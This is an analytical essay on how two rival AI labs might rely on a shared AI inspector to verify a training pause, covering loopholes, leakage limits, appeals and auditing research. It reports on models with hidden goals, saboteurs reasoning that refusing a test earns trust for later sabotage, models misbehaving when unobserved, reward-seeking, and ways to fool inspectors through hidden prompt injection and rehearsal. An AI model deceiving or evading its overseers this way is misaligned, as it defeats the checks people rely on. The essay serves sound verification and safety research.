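2. A program tells each agent that both agents have passed, then sends it 200 mock requests from a list that both labs signed.
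3. Another program adds up the computation in the requests that the agent approves, and compares the total with the limit.
4. The inspector reads the agent's instructions and responses and answers the question: "If both agents passed, would this agent start a training run above the limit during the next six months?"
5. A final program combines the results into "pass", "fail", "unsure" or "error". It releases that word at a fixed time and erases everything else.

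The scheduler's settings are on the list because even an excellent model can lack information it needs, and rewording the question wouldn't supply it. Rinberg gives the example of an inspector that can't tell how a cluster allocates its chips without knowing how the scheduler works.

The labs also have to decide what happens after an "unsure" or an "error". Counting "unsure" as a pass gives Lab A a reason to make its agent's instructions as confusing as possible, but counting it as a fail may lose an honest lab its deal because its instructions are untidy. Errors are harder to handle, because a crash can be accidental or caused by a file that Lab A damaged on purpose. If every error allows another attempt, Lab A can keep crashing inspections that seem to be going badly. One reasonable rule is to allow a single rerun, with exactly the same files, after an "unsure" or an error, and to count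 the inspection as a fail if the rerun also ends in either.

### Words that favour one side

The labs can find weak points in the step 4 question by trying it on mock cases before they sign. Each lab invents some cases and privately writes down the answers it considers right. They then exchange lists and put every case to the inspector several times. If the labs disagree, they have found a gap in the deal. If they agree but the inspector gives a different answer, the wording doesn't convey what they meant.

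Sometimes the inspector's answer changes from one run to the next, which usually means the case is borderline. Rowstron saw this with subjective questions about code, such as whether it was production quality. Across 21 collections of code, 18 verdicts changed when the auditing system received an unrelated paper alongside the same code.

For Labs A and B, the mock cases might turn up the following problems.

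| Words in the question | Mock case | Lab that wants a "pass" | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a training run" | The agent trains four models at separate sites, with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each, and merges them | A, which has chips at many sites | Count all training that feeds into one model |
| "start" | The agent resumes a run that it suspended the day before the deal | A, which has a half-finished run | "start, resume or extend" |
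| "start" | The agent prepares a run and asks an engineer to launch it | Either | Add "or help anyone else to do so" |
| "above the limit" | The agent spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 5 × 10²⁵ on generating the training data | B, which trains mostly on generated data | Say whether data generation counts |

Regulators have struggled with the same words. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the EU's guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data, as distinct from smaller experimental runs that may come first. In a deal between rivals, this distinction would tempt Lab A to call its four smaller runs experiments, though it is sensible for a regulator. Splitting a run is also realistic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of recent work by its governance researchers includes a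 paper on how far distributed training, which spreads one job over several sites, threatens attempts to govern AI through computing power.

Whether a lab is "above the limit" depends on what counts as training compute, and the European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines to defining and estimating this. The total includes generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. Lab B could fairly object to counting synthetic data, since much of what a lab generates never ends up in a final training run. Lab A could reply that if generating data doesn't count, Lab B will move as much work as possible into it.

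The guidelines set the threshold for modified models at a third of the computation used for the original. If the labs adopted a similar threshold without adding modifications together, a lab could extend a model four times, each time using just under a third of the original computation, and bring the total to more than double the original.

The word "start" caused trouble for outside observers in November 2026, when Anthropic announced a delay of its own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved "pretraining" of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is only the initial stage, so the word doesn't cover further training of existing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins.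 Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research is which. Anthropic is free to make those choices in a voluntary delay, but Lab B couldn't base its own restraint on a promise that left so much to the other side's judgement.

Both labs face the same question, but a loophole in it most helps the lab whose next project fits through it. If the question only covers whether a lab will "start" a run, and only Lab A has a half-finished one, A can resume it and B could lose the race. Each lab should therefore be suspicious of any wording that its rival defends unusually hard. For the same reason, the mock cases a lab proposes can reveal its secrets. If A keeps asking about resumed runs, B will guess that A has one, so each lab would do well to pad its list with cases it doesn't care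 about.

A question worded to close every loophole can be too broad. "All training that feeds into one model" could include hundreds of routine experiments whose lessons went into the final design, and an inspector that took the phrase literally would fail honest agents. In terms of the accuracy condition, broader wording lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

### How much the answers can reveal

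With the question fixed, Lab A can work out the most that Lab B could learn from the answers. Suppose B receives n answers, each of which is one of m permitted words. The first answer has m possibilities and so does the second, which makes m × m possible pairs, and mⁿ possible sequences of n answers. Since k bits can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, the answers carry at most

log₂(mⁿ) = n × log₂ m

bits. This holds even if B chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and even if the inspector secretly works for B, because B still sees only one of the mⁿ sequences.

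Rowstron proposes a budget of about 40 questions per session, with four permitted answers to each. A session can then release at most 40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits. Rinberg describes a recurring audit that releases one bit a week, or 52 bits a year. If Labs A and B inspect each other monthly for six months with four permitted answers, each can learn at most 12 bits about the other's agent, or 6 if they allow only "pass" and "fail".

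Eighty bits is about ten characters of plain text. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so copying it through such a channel would take at least 20 billion sessions. Short secrets are more exposed. An attacker who may ask any yes-or-no question can ask whether the first bit of an encryption key is 1, then the second, and so on. A 256-bit key is too long for one 80-bit session, but four sessions would be enough if the attacker could get the inspector to use all four permitted answers as a code. The labs therefore need a limit for the whole deal as well as for each session.

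The bound limits the number of bits regardless of their meaning, and sometimes one bit is enough to reveal the whole secret. Suppose Lab B has corrupted the inspector and wants to know whether Lab A uses a certain training technique. The inspector could fail A's agent if A uses the technique and pass the agent otherwise. A might later prove that the failing verdict was wrong, but B would already have its answer, even though the signed plan, the output filter and the one-bit limit had all worked as designed.

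The labs could reduce the leak by releasing a single verdict on both agents, "deal" or "no deal". After a "no deal", an honest Lab A couldn't be sure whether the inspector had failed B's agent or its own. That protects both labs' secrets, but neither would know whether it had anything to appeal against.

When an answer arrives can also carry information. If it can come at any second within a 20-minute period, its timing can convey up to log₂ 1,200, or about 10 bits, on top of the one or two bits in the word itself. An inspector might also reveal something unintentionally by taking longer over complicated instructions. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. The draft plan for A and B similarly releases the verdict at a fixed time.

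### Appealing against a fail

Since a false alarm can cost honest labs their deal, they need some way to contest a fail. Rinberg's appeals procedure relies on the idea that if a fail is wrong, there must be some evidence that would show it. It works like this:

1. After a fail, the inspected party has a set period in which to respond.
2. It submits exonerating evidence in one of two forms. It can make the smallest change to its data that removes the problem, such as correcting a typing error that confused the inspector. Or it can propose a further question whose answer would clear it, for instance whether a suspicious name refers to one of its own products.
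3. The enclave evaluates the evidence under prompts that both parties have signed. The inspected party therefore can't use the appeal to send data out, and the receiving party can't use it to widen the inspection.
4. The enclave records the outcome in a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit. The ledger shows rejected questions, appeals and rejected appeals. For each successful appeal it adds a few words such as "Corrected a misspelled name."

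An honest party's ledger should show an occasional successful correction, while the ledger of a party that keeps submitting slightly different versions until one gets through will show many rejections.

Rinberg argues that designers can use a stricter inspector, which misses fewer cheats, because appeals correct false alarms. That is true only if cheats rarely win their appeals. Suppose the inspector fails 10% of honest agents and appeals clear 80% of those. The false-alarm rate falls to 2%, and the chance that two honest labs lose their deal falls from 19% to 4%. Suppose also that the inspector misses 1% of cheats, and that appeals wrongly clear 2% of the cheats it catches. The overall miss rate rises from 1% to almost 3%. If a lone cheat wins 100, honesty is the better choice only when the miss rate is below about 2%, so adding these appeals would break a deal that would otherwise hold.

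The procedure suits questions about what a file contains better than questions about what an agent would do. If the inspector failed Lab A's agent because its instructions mention "the Everest run", Lab A can propose a further question to establish that Everest is a fire drill. But the inspector may have judged from the agent's general manner that it would probably race. Lab A could then offer more mock requests in which the agent behaves well, but a lab with a cheating agent could do the same. Lab A could also offer the other form of evidence, a small change to the data, but an agent with edited instructions is a new agent. The labs should put it through the full inspection again, and Lab A should have to use that version afterwards.

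The few words of explanation in the ledger can also leak information. If a model writes five words, each chosen from a vocabulary of a thousand, the note can carry about 50 bits, nearly as much as a year of weekly verdicts. The labs could limit each note to 3 bits by replacing free text with a list of eight standard reasons.

A more serious weakness is that the ledger records only what happens in the enclave. Lab A can try a thousand versions of an appeal on its own copy of the inspector and submit the one that worked. The ledger would then show a single successful correction, just as it would for an honest lab. Rinberg offers two defences against such practice, both intended mainly for hidden text that steers the model. The plan can authorise several models and let the enclave choose one at random, so that a trick has to work on all of them. Each side can also place its own secret detector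 in front of the inspector, so that the other side can't practise against it.

The secret detector creates a new problem, however, because Lab A can't check what it is looking for. Lab B's detector reads A's private material and reports whether it found anything wrong, so B could make it look for a particular training technique and report that as an attempted attack. Rinberg would limit the detector to reading and to very small outputs, which keeps the leak to about one bit per run. But that bit would still answer a question B chose, and the signed plan was meant to allow only questions A had agreed to.

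### Whether appeals favour the richer side

The party that failed has to do the work of appealing, which is easier for some parties than others. A lab that sees only the word "fail" can privately run the inspector on its own agent and read the inspector's reasoning, which is the best possible guide to a successful appeal. This takes computing power and skilled staff. Practising appeals in private takes them too, and a rich cheat can practise far more than a poor honest party. Labs A and B are probably close enough in size that this wouldn't matter much, but it would matter a good deal between a large AI company and one of its customers, or between a large country and a small one.

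A limit of, say, two appeals each would stop a party from winning by persistence. The richer side's appeals would still be better, because it would have tested them thoroughly beforehand. The parties could also agree in advance on a list of further questions that an appeal may use. This would reduce the advantage of having more money, but the list might contain no question that could clear an honest party with an unusual problem. The parties could also share the cost of appeals, so that a stricter inspector wouldn't put the greatest burden on the side with the smaller budget.

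Delay can also favour the richer side. If Lab B must keep holding back while Lab A's appeal is open, a cheating Lab A gains time by appealing, and more with every extension. The simplest remedy is to free both labs from any restraint until the appeal is over. Both can then race, which removes the cheat's advantage but leaves an honest lab without its deal while it waits. The lab that can better afford a few more weeks of racing will be in less of a hurry to finish the appeal.

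## Testing whether an AI inspector can find what it is asked to find

Labs A and B can estimate an inspector's miss rate before they rely on it by giving it some agents that would break the deal and some that would keep it, without revealing which are which, and counting its mistakes. Researchers have run many similar tests on AI auditors, and the results depend heavily on the task. Checking a document or a codebase for flaws is the easiest. Finding a hidden tendency in a model is harder, because the tendency may show up only in certain conversations. Predicting what a model will do in a situation it has never been in is harder still. The deal depends on that kind of prediction, since neither agent has yet passed a real inspection and then had six months to act on the result.

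### Checking documents and code

AI auditors do well when everything relevant is in the files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes auditors that look for mistakes, such as ambiguous instructions, in the tests researchers use to score AI agents. On one set of tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the known flaws exactly, or 95.8% counting partial matches. Adding summaries of how agents had attempted the tasks raised exact matches to 87.5%, which is one more flaw.

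These figures count a flaw as found if any of the five models found it. Labs A and B could use the same rule and fail an agent if any of five inspectors objected, but then a false alarm from any one inspector would fail an honest agent. If each inspector independently failed 5% of honest agents, the group would fail about 23%.

Parts of the labs' question are of this kind. For example, an inspector can check whether an agent's instructions mention a suspended run, or whether the scheduler would accept a job above the limit.

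### Finding a hidden tendency

Researchers test an auditor by training a known behaviour into a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents for this work. The first investigated a model with a secret goal, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success depended largely on interpretability tools and a way to search the training data.

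The second agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a human had to review the transcripts. Researchers told the third agent which behaviour to look for, and it built a test for that behaviour. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Since the signed plan specifies what a joint inspector should look for, 88% is probably a better guide for Labs A and B than 13%. But most of the third agent's failures involved subtle or rare behaviours, and a lab planning to cheat would try to make its agent's behaviour subtle and rare.

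*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including constant flattery and a preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Their auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and could submit ten guesses about each model it audited.

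With ordinary chat alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. These were outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal its fault. Tools that read the target's internals did worse, and one meant to steer targets towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the targets claimed faults they didn't have.

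The agent's success rate varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the models that had learned from invented documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with example conversations and the stronger training, it succeeded in only 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Lab A can choose how to disguise its agent, so Lab B should give more weight to the 22.2%.

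Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their agent often failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that read the target's internals pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The researchers think checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the right one, which is encouraging for a joint inspector because the labs supply the hypothesis.

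All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, along with benign models, though only two. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

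Working alone, the automated agent reported only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the sabotage got lost in its overall report, which covered thousands of transcripts, many with other odd behaviour. A joint inspector would have no human reader to catch this. In their plan, the labs could require the inspector to reread the worst transcripts before deciding and forbid it to rely on average scores. The saboteurs in this test also had no training in hiding what they did.

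### What access to the weights adds

Auditors with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while those with white-box access also have its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an intermediate arrangement called de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. An enclave would give a joint inspector this kind of access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes such a system and judges the underlying hardware ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the software that takes the measurements.

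According to *AI Integrity* (2026), white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how this might work in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each model had a twin that always behaved well. Ten prompting methods, such as writing the first words of a model's answer for it, failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their twins.

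Kane and colleagues then trained every model a little further, on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a small random fraction *p* of its adjustable weights change. If a model already has the tendency, a small change should be enough to bring it out in ordinary conversations. They express the result as a ratio:

*R* = (behaviour score after training a fraction *p*) / (behaviour score after training all adjustable weights).

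A high *R* suggests that the model already had the tendency. When 5% of the weights could change, each misbehaving model showed its behaviour more strongly than its twin did. The method also detected a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. At 5%, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which a large search had never found the model doing.

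The auditor doesn't have to know what triggers the behaviour, which would help Lab B if Lab A's agent were waiting for a secret phrase. The labs would, however, need an honest agent with a similar job for comparison, because starting training runs is part of the agent's ordinary work, and even an honest agent might quickly learn to start oversized ones. Lab A would have to supply this second agent, and Lab B would have to believe it was honest. Kane and colleagues have not yet established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

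Other white-box tools are meant to translate a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, into something readable. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Sheshadri and colleagues used a set of these from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and got little benefit overall. The autoencoders did help with one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the better prompting tools succeeded in 15.

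Activation oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested four oracles, which answered correctly on 17% to 65% of samples. Current oracles also don't provide a confidence estimate, which a lab would want before it ended a deal based on an oracle's answer. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in ordinary sentences. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce the number of false claims in those descriptions. They also found that training the autoencoders for longer can make them worse at some auditing tasks.

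Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. Interpretability researchers had turned to autoencoders because a single neuron need not correspond to a single concept, but individual neurons may be more useful than they had assumed. This could simplify inspection for rivals, because an autoencoder is another trained component that both labs would have to trust, whereas the neurons are already part of the agent.

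### Predicting a choice the agent has not yet faced

Even a clear view of an agent's current thoughts may be little help in predicting its future decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how well auditors could predict a model's decisions. They trained 720 small models to follow secret rules that each based a yes-or-no decision on one to four of ten facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts included the level of oversight and whether logging was on. The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

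From those examples alone, it was right about 75% of the time. The best white-box tool, which estimates how much each fact influences the answer, raised this to about 80%. Most of the other tools didn't reliably improve accuracy, because they mainly showed which facts the model was reading and gave little information about which ones affected its decision. For rules that used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%. This was hardly better than guessing the same answer every time, since some of these models gave one answer in up to 60% of cases.

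Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their decisions honestly and others to explain them falsely. Auditors that used honest explanations scored 81.8%, while those that used false ones scored 73.1%, slightly worse than if they hadn't asked for an explanation. An inspector shouldn't give much weight to an agent's own account of why it would hold back.

A real inspector would have some advantages over these auditors because it could choose its own questions and ask far more than ten, and all the methods improved with more examples. But the rules of a real agent would be much more complicated than four yes-or-no tests.

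In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model kept misreading a line of code because two values in it were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked an AI auditor to predict, from a transcript, whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders didn't improve its predictions. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

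Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can try the change and see what happens. Labs A and B should do the same wherever they can, which is the purpose of the 200 mock requests in their draft plan. Trials have limits too, because a single forbidden run started by Lab A's agent would break the deal. If the agent would start one in response to 1 request in 100, then 200 independent requests have an 87% chance of exposing it, but at 1 request in 1,000 the chance falls to 18%.

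### When the agent recognises a test

Trials also assume that the agent acts as it would outside the inspection. That assumption fails if the model has evaluation awareness, the tendency to behave differently because it recognises a test. One of the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained came close to demonstrating this. In a simulated emergency, an employee pressed it to release an AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, and considered that the request might be a test and that refusing could earn trust for later sabotage. It refused, and an inspector that saw only the refusal would have passed it.

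OpenAI describes a more general problem, reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a training signal, a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. Such a model could hold back during inspection because inspectors reward restraint, but race when it expects a reward for winning.

If a cheating agent recognises the inspection in a fraction *r* of cases, and behaves perfectly whenever it does, an inspector that judges only behaviour will miss at least a fraction *r* of cheats. In the mildest version of the labs' dilemma, the agent would have to fail to recognise the inspection more than half the time. If a lone cheat wins 100, that threshold rises to 98%.

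Kane and colleagues tested models whose misbehavior was cued by a plain statement about whether anyone would review their answers. Under all ten prompting methods, these models misbehaved about as often as their honest counterparts. An inspector that relied on those conversations would pass cheats and honest agents at about the same rate, so a deal like the labs' could not survive.

More realistic tests should help. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* updated a widely used auditing tool to make its scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Labs A and B could go further by giving the inspector Lab A's real scheduling records, so that it could replay genuine requests with only the size of the run changed. The draft plan's fixed list of requests is a weakness because Lab A could train its agent to recognise every one. It would be safer to sign a method for generating requests and let the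 enclave produce new ones for each inspection.

The inspector could also search the agent's internals for signs that it has recognised the test. Developers already use interpretability tools for this when a model doesn't mention its suspicions. But Karvonen and colleagues note that these cases have no known right answer, so it's hard to know how far to trust the tools.

### Planted behaviours and real ones

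Most of these tests use behaviours that researchers planted, usually with a short burst of extra training. Karvonen and colleagues explain why planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. The extra training tends to leave traces of a concept unrelated to the current conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. A behaviour that arises naturally is often caused by an ordinary feature of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", which does not stand out in this way.

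*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily tools can read a planted quirk also depends strongly on the training method, and that few of the patterns carry over from one family of models or one tool to another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped an auditor find racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding age bias. The auditor also did better with chat alone when a model tended to state its bias.

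Lab A's cheating agent could be of either kind. If A hurriedly added the intention to race, the agent might resemble the test models, although A could try several training methods and keep the one that made the intention hardest to read with its own tools. If the agent would race because A had spent months training it to win, the published success rates could be much too optimistic.

### Which deals today's inspectors could support

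At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the labs can tolerate a miss rate of up to 45% if a lone cheat wins 5, and up to 1.8% if it wins 100. A few of the tests provide figures to compare with these limits, and *AgentDecept* (2026) provides another. It tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could find runs in which an agent had falsified something, using records of AI agents at work.

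| Test | Auditor | Hidden behaviours missed | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only | 64.5% | No honest models in the test |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best tool | 42.0% | No honest models in the test |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human with an AI agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| *AgentDecept* | Probe, lenient setting | 81.1% | 1% of neutral turns |
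| *AgentDecept* | Probe, strict setting | 43.2% | 2% of neutral turns |

Two of the miss rates are just under 45%, but neither is safe to rely on. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had ten guesses, and still missed 77.8% on average on the hardest group of models. An inspector that could make ten accusations against every agent would fail many honest ones. The probe's false-alarm rate applies to single turns of a conversation. If one flagged turn were enough to fail an agent, and errors were independent, 20 neutral turns would produce a false alarm about a third of the time. The tolerable miss rate would then fall to about 33%, which the probe exceeds. The probe also recognises deception after it has happened, but the labs want to prevent a run before it happens.

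As a rough comparison, suppose an inspector's verdicts were right as often as the predictions of Zhong and colleagues' auditors, with errors equally common for honest and cheating agents. At 80% accuracy, an honest agent would be four times as likely to pass as a cheat, which is enough to support a deal as long as a lone cheat wins no more than 9. At 60%, an honest agent would be only one and a half times as likely to pass, which is too little for even the mildest deal.

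Inspectors of this quality could support bargains whose breach would be visible in files, such as a ban on certain scheduler settings. They might also support a pause in short stages, if cheating for one month gains a lab little and neither lab has put much effort into disguise. None of these results would justify a deal in which a lone cheat wins 100. But some of the auditors were weak by current standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 25,000 tokens for each investigation, and a joint inspector could be a far stronger model with a far larger budget, so the labs should rerun the tests with the model they intend to use.

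The labs would need many test cases. Treutlein and colleagues caught three saboteurs out of three, but that result is statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 63%. For the labs to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 45%, the inspector would have to catch six independent cheats out of six. To be equally confident that it is below 1.8%, the inspector would have to catch 165 out of 165. The labs would have to build most of those cheating agents themselves, and Lab A has an incentive to leave its best disguise out of the collection.

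## Choosing the model so that neither side tilts the choice

One lab has to propose an inspector before the labs can test it, and Lab A may know something about its proposal that Lab B doesn't. For example, the model might overlook a certain disguise, or tend to approve text that sounds like A's own agent. A could still recommend the model as cheap, accurate and open, and all of that might be true.

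### Five kinds of candidate

| Candidate | Who could have tampered with it | Who can check it | How capable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's own closed model | A | A fully, B only by testing it | Probably the best available |
| A closed model from a third country | Its developer or that country's government | The developer fully, the labs only by testing it | Probably well behind the leaders |
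| A public open-weight model | Its developer, and anyone who supplied training data | Both labs, except for how it was trained | Some months behind |
| A model the labs train together | Either lab | Both labs, including the training data | Depends on what they spend and share |
| One model from each lab, with both required to pass | Each lab, its own model | Each lab, its own model | As good as the labs' own models |

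The gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. These figures cover only public models. Lab A's agent may be a more advanced private model, so an open inspector could face an agent much more capable than itself. Even the leading closed models have limits. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its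 employees.

Both labs can study an open model's weights, but they can't retrace its training. None of the 16 notable open releases in a Mozilla survey came with the full recipe for its training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Good open models may also become scarcer. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

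A model from a third country avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but its developer may have interests of its own. If both labs are American, Kimi K3.1 Pro is both open and from a third country. A Chinese developer might want both labs to pause for as long as possible, and would then want its model to approve both labs regardless of what their agents were going to do.

Training an inspector together would let both labs see everything that went into it. But to make it as good as their own models, they would have to share the training methods they are trying to protect. If they started from an open model to save money, they would inherit whatever its developer had put into it.

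With one inspector from each lab, Lab A can rig its own model to pass A's agent, but the agent still has to get past B's model, so neither lab has to trust a pass from its rival's model alone. But a second inspector causes more false alarms. If each model independently fails 10% of honest agents, 19% of honest agents fail at least one inspection, and two honest labs lose their deal 34% of the time, compared with 19% with a single inspector. Lab B could also rig its model to fail A's agent as an excuse to leave the deal.

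### Open weights and rehearsal

If an inspector is open for Lab B to study, Lab A can also test versions of its agent's instructions on its own copy until it finds one that the copy always passes.

Current open models seem vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of AI models in December 2026 that includes their resistance to such attacks. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that the test allowed 15 attacks, far fewer than Lab A could try in private. If hidden text in an agent's instructions worked as often on an inspector, Kimi would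 miss too many cheats for even the mildest version of the labs' deal, which allows a miss rate of 45%. Gemini would slightly exceed the 1.8% limit that applies when a lone cheat wins 100.

A closed model prevents everyone except its owner from rehearsing in this way. If Lab A owns the inspector, A can practise and B can't, which is worse for B than an open model. A third party's closed model is better in this respect, although the labs could still practise on it if the developer sells access to the public. They could also practise on a similar model, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports this pattern in a large 2025 competition.

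A closed model could leak little of Lab A's secrets through its verdict, which carries only one or two bits. That limit doesn't protect Lab B from a dishonest pass, which takes only one bit.

A closed inspector is therefore most suitable when only one side relies on the verdict. For example, a regulator inspecting Lab A can bring its own closed model, since it has no reason to deceive itself, and the output limit protects most of A's secrets. A can't rehearse against the model, and its only worries are being failed unfairly and the few bits that leak.

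A mutual deal could consist of two such inspections, with B's closed model examining A's agent and A's examining B's. The result is almost the same as requiring a pass from both labs' models, since nobody expects a lab's model to give that lab's own agent a fail. This arrangement is the most serious alternative to a joint inspector, and it suits labs that fear a missed cheat more than a false accusation. A joint inspector is better if the labs expect to argue about fail verdicts, because both can rerun an open model on cases like the disputed one.

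### Judges that favour their relatives

An inspector can be unfair even if nobody has tampered with it. Many researchers have looked for self-preference, the tendency of an AI judge to rate its own answers, or those of related models, too highly. If Lab A built its agent from the same family of models as the inspector, Lab A might get an advantage that neither lab intended.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from all four, without letting any model judge its own text. They measured each family's bias toward its own answers by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, and was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Measuring only how much more often a judge picked its own family than the others gave a bias of 16 points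 for Qwen and almost none for Yi, because that measure also reflects answer quality, and Qwen's answers were better while Yi's were worse.

Labs A and B should measure bias in the same way, by showing the same mock agents to several inspectors. An inspector that passes A's agents more often than the other inspectors do shows a stronger sign of bias than one that only passes A's agents more often than B's, since A's agents may be more honest.

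Familiarity seems to be part of the explanation. Judges favour text that they find easy to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some preference remained among outputs that were about equally predictable to the judges, even though the judges were scoring against fixed criteria. If the inspector is an open model, Lab A could exploit familiarity by having a copy of the model rewrite the agent's instructions in the inspector's own style.

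Hiding which lab an agent belongs to won't solve this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Concealing the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%.

Other results are less consistent. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 showed no clear bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for preference towards three model families and found no significant effect. The labs therefore can't assume that an inspector related to A's agent will help A, and have to measure each candidate's bias separately.

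These experiments mostly concern written answers, and it isn't clear how far they apply to verdicts on agents. If family preference raised a cheating agent's chance of passing by 3.4 points, it would make little difference to a deal in which the labs can tolerate a miss rate of 45%, but it would make a deal with a limit of 1.8% unworkable.

### National slant

If the labs are in different countries, each may suspect that models from the other country favor that country. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else. It then swapped the countries of the person asking and the person affected, and checked whether this changed if the model helped or refused.

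The models' slant didn't depend on the developer's country. Both American and Chinese models were more willing to help others take power from the US than to help Americans take power from others. When nobody would lose power, they favoured the US. The effects were small, with refusal rates on opposite sides of the US–China divide differing by at most 1.7 percentage points.

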